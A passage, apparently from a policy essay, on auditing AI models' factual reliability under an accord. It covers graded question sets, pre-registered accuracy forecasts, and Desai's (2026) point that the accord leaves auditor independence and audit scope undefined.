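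The auditor would have to ask the model questions about the same names and grade the answers, because counts alone would not show whether the model is reliable. Before seeing any results, the company could write down the accuracy it expects in each subject. Comparing these forecasts with the graded answers would show whether they are accurate enough to use in deciding where the model may answer without search.

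All of this depends on terms that the accord leaves open. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an audit or what makes an auditor independent, and argues that auditors need enough evidence and the freedom to report unfavourable findings. Desai's firm sells such audits and would benefit from stricter standards, but under the accord as written, a company could indeed choose an auditor, agree on a scope that leaves out the training corpus, and still meet its commitment.
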